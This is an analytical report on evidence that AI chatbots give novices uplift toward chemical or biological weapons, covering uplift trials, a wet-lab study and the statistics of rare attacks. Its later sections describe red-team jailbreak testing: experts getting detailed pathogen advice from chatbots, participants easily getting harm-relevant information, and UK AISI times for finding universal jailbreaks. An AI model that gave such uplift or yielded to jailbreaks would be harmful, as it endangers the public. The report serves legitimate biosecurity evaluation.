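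A North Carolina man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan over several months to poison him with prescription drugs. He became severely ill in July 2025 and recovered. Prosecutors dropped charges of attempted murder and food contamination in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). Even if the allegations are true, this would be an attempt to kill one man with medicines, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the US Supreme Court held that a federal law on chemical weapons did not cover a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover.

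People also made poisons at home before chatbots could help them. According to the US Department of Justice, Pascale Ferrier pleaded guilty to having made ricin in Quebec in September 2020 and mailed it to President Trump and eight Texas law enforcement officials. ChatGPT came out more than two years after she mailed it. If police find a chat log in a similar case, they will still have to ask whether the person could have made the poison without a chatbot.

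As far as the public record shows, terrorist groups, including Boko Haram's two factions, have got no further. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Indian charge sheet about a man who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a 2025 bombing in Delhi. That case concerned conventional explosives.

### Early experiments with written plans

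With so few cases to study, researchers have tried to measure uplift directly. In the first experiments, people only had to write something.

In a study by the research organisation RAND, published in January 2024, small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

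OpenAI published a larger experiment the same month, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called the gains inconclusive because it had tested many outcomes at once, which makes a chance finding more likely, but acknowledged that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if tested alone.

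Both studies used models from 2023, so their results are dated. By 2025, Anthropic had a clearer result. It gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, but did not claim that it definitely had. The size of the effect was uncertain because each group had only about eight to ten people. The score measured how good a plan looked to experts, and nobody tried to carry one out.

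### The laboratory trial

The best test of whether chatbots help with physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to teach themselves skills needed to make a virus, working with a harmless one.

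The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they got safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The companies' filters for detecting dangerous conversations were off, so the trial mostly measured what the models could contribute, not how well guardrails worked. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

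There were five tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not help more people finish, but only nine people finished, so the comparison is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

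Some results suggested a smaller benefit. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate. They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

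Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think less of them, while those without access increasingly believed that a chatbot would have helped. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks, and a novice can't easily tell when a chatbot is wrong.

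The trial may overstate what a novice could achieve alone, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials, do everything in order and avoid attention. But an attacker could also spend more than eight weeks on the work and use a newer model. The models in the trial were about 18 months old by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

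The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the three companies that made the models, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient result later.

### Why the gains are larger on a screen

Experiments that need only a computer have found much more uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

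The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than novices who were using them, so a participant could sometimes have improved by copying the model's answer. Copying would raise a score on a written test, but a participant in a laboratory would still have to do the physical work.

Guardrails did not hinder participants much. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm. However, the participants were not would-be attackers, and some had experience testing language models.

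The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found a large effect on written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of the internet group of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with a model, which is 2.7 times as high.

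The institute also reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model, so these results don't show that the model helped. More determined people may both ask more questions and keep working for longer, which could explain the link between use and success. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in their cell-growing task.

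The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also raises the possibility that AI could help a trained scientist work in a neighbouring field, which trials with novices can't test. Such a scientist already knows how to handle equipment and may need the kind of written advice that models give well. Anthropic's framework partly allows for this by considering misusers who have science degrees.

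A related problem is that tests by experts don't show how far a novice would get. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts got strikingly detailed suggestions from public chatbots about making and using dangerous pathogens. The tests show that the chatbots would discuss the subject, but an expert knows what to ask and which answers to trust.

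#### Comparing one model with another

Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus got more help from its Beam model than from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection used the trial as one input in deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the risk.

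The comparison suits that decision because an attacker could already download Kimi K3, but it can hide a gradual increase. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 15% over the previous one, every comparison would show a modest effect, but the chance would have roughly doubled (1.15^5 ≈ 2). Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic mentions for novel weapons, avoids this problem.

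### What four years without an attack can show

ChatGPT has been public for about four years, and there is no known case of a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack planned with a chatbot. Such attacks are rare, so four years without a known case is weak evidence that the danger is small.

Suppose such attacks happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of having none in four years is then e^(−4r). The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

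e^(−4r) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75 a year

By this calculation, the average could be as high as three attacks every four years and still be consistent with the record. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but their reasons come from other evidence. For example, no group outside a government killed thousands of people with a chemical or biological weapon in the 50 years before ChatGPT. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.06 attacks a year for that period, but that limit can't show how much chatbots have changed the rate since.

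The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. If only the past year is relevant, the upper limit rises to 3 a year. Also, preparing an attack takes time, so a person who began with a recent model might not have finished yet.

Four years without an attack count against the most alarming predictions. If attacks happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 2%. But those four years provide almost no evidence about smaller risks. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

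If chatbots had made chemical and biological weapons easy to build, one would expect failed attempts, arrests and small poisonings before a successful mass attack. The public record contains very few of these, which may be more informative than the lack of a catastrophe. But cases may also be missing from the record because companies suspend suspicious users without telling the police, as OpenAI did with the accounts in the Journal's investigation.

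Some people who could build such weapons may not want to. Byman and Subrahmanian write that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, which are hard to carry out and could kill their own supporters. The main exceptions are cults and people who hate society as a whole. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. A chatbot might supply some of the expertise such a group lacks, but it would help much less with the other obstacles CSIS lists, such as equipment, materials and organisation.

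### Rare catastrophes and common harms

The usual argument for giving these weapons priority is based on multiplying a small chance of an attack by a very large number of deaths. The table shows this calculation for an attack that would kill a million people, using invented probabilities.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year | Chance of no attack in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
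| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

By expected deaths, the catastrophe in the first row is ten times as important as a more ordinary harm that kills 100 people every year. In the second row it is equally important, and in the third it is a tenth as important. Which harm should take priority therefore depends on which row is right. Recorded cases can't show that, because four years without an attack were almost certain in all three.

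Uplift experiments estimate how much a model multiplies a person's chance of success, but not what that chance was without the model. Suppose chatbots made an attack 1.4 times as likely, which is the laboratory trial's estimate for a single task. They would add 400 expected deaths a year if the figure without chatbots was 1,000, but only four if it was 10. Estimating that figure would require knowing how many people seriously try to make such weapons and how often they would succeed without a chatbot.

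The assumed death toll affects the estimate as much as the assumed probability does. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a billion deaths also comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so anyone free to choose the death toll can make almost any remote danger look urgent. Any such estimate therefore needs evidence for both the probability and the death toll. This is no reason to ignore pandemics, which have killed millions.

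Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism thinks too much of the attention and money in AI safety goes to catastrophic scenarios, including weapons of mass destruction and AI escaping human control. He accepts that work on these hypothetical dangers is legitimate, but argues that it takes time away from harms that are already happening, such as fraud, radicalisation and the sexual exploitation of children. He may still be right about this, but his organisation works on terrorism and would benefit if funders agreed with him.

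The case for prevention, which also shapes the companies' risk frameworks, is that the first engineered epidemic might kill more people than all other recorded misuse before anyone could improve the filters. OpenAI took this view in June 2025, when it increased its testing because it expected its models to become capable of "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025). It had no attack to cite, but wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait for one before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Byman and Subrahmanian, who doubt that AI will transform terrorism, similarly conclude that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance."

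If prevention works, there will be no attacks to record, so a lack of attacks can't prove either that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary. Supporters of prevention need some other way to test whether the money is well spent, because otherwise they could justify any amount of spending.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a jailbreak that would work on a wide range of requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute has found such jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a determined expert could still bypass the safeguards, but a novice would probably need much longer.

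The institute also found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of harmful request. This partly supports Hadley, since companies have built some of their strongest defences for biology. Biology may also be easier to defend, because some dangerous biology requests have few innocent uses. But even if biological weapons are the greatest danger, an extra month of work might now prevent more harm in an area that companies have neglected. A company deciding where to spend that month would need to compare how much the work would reduce each risk.
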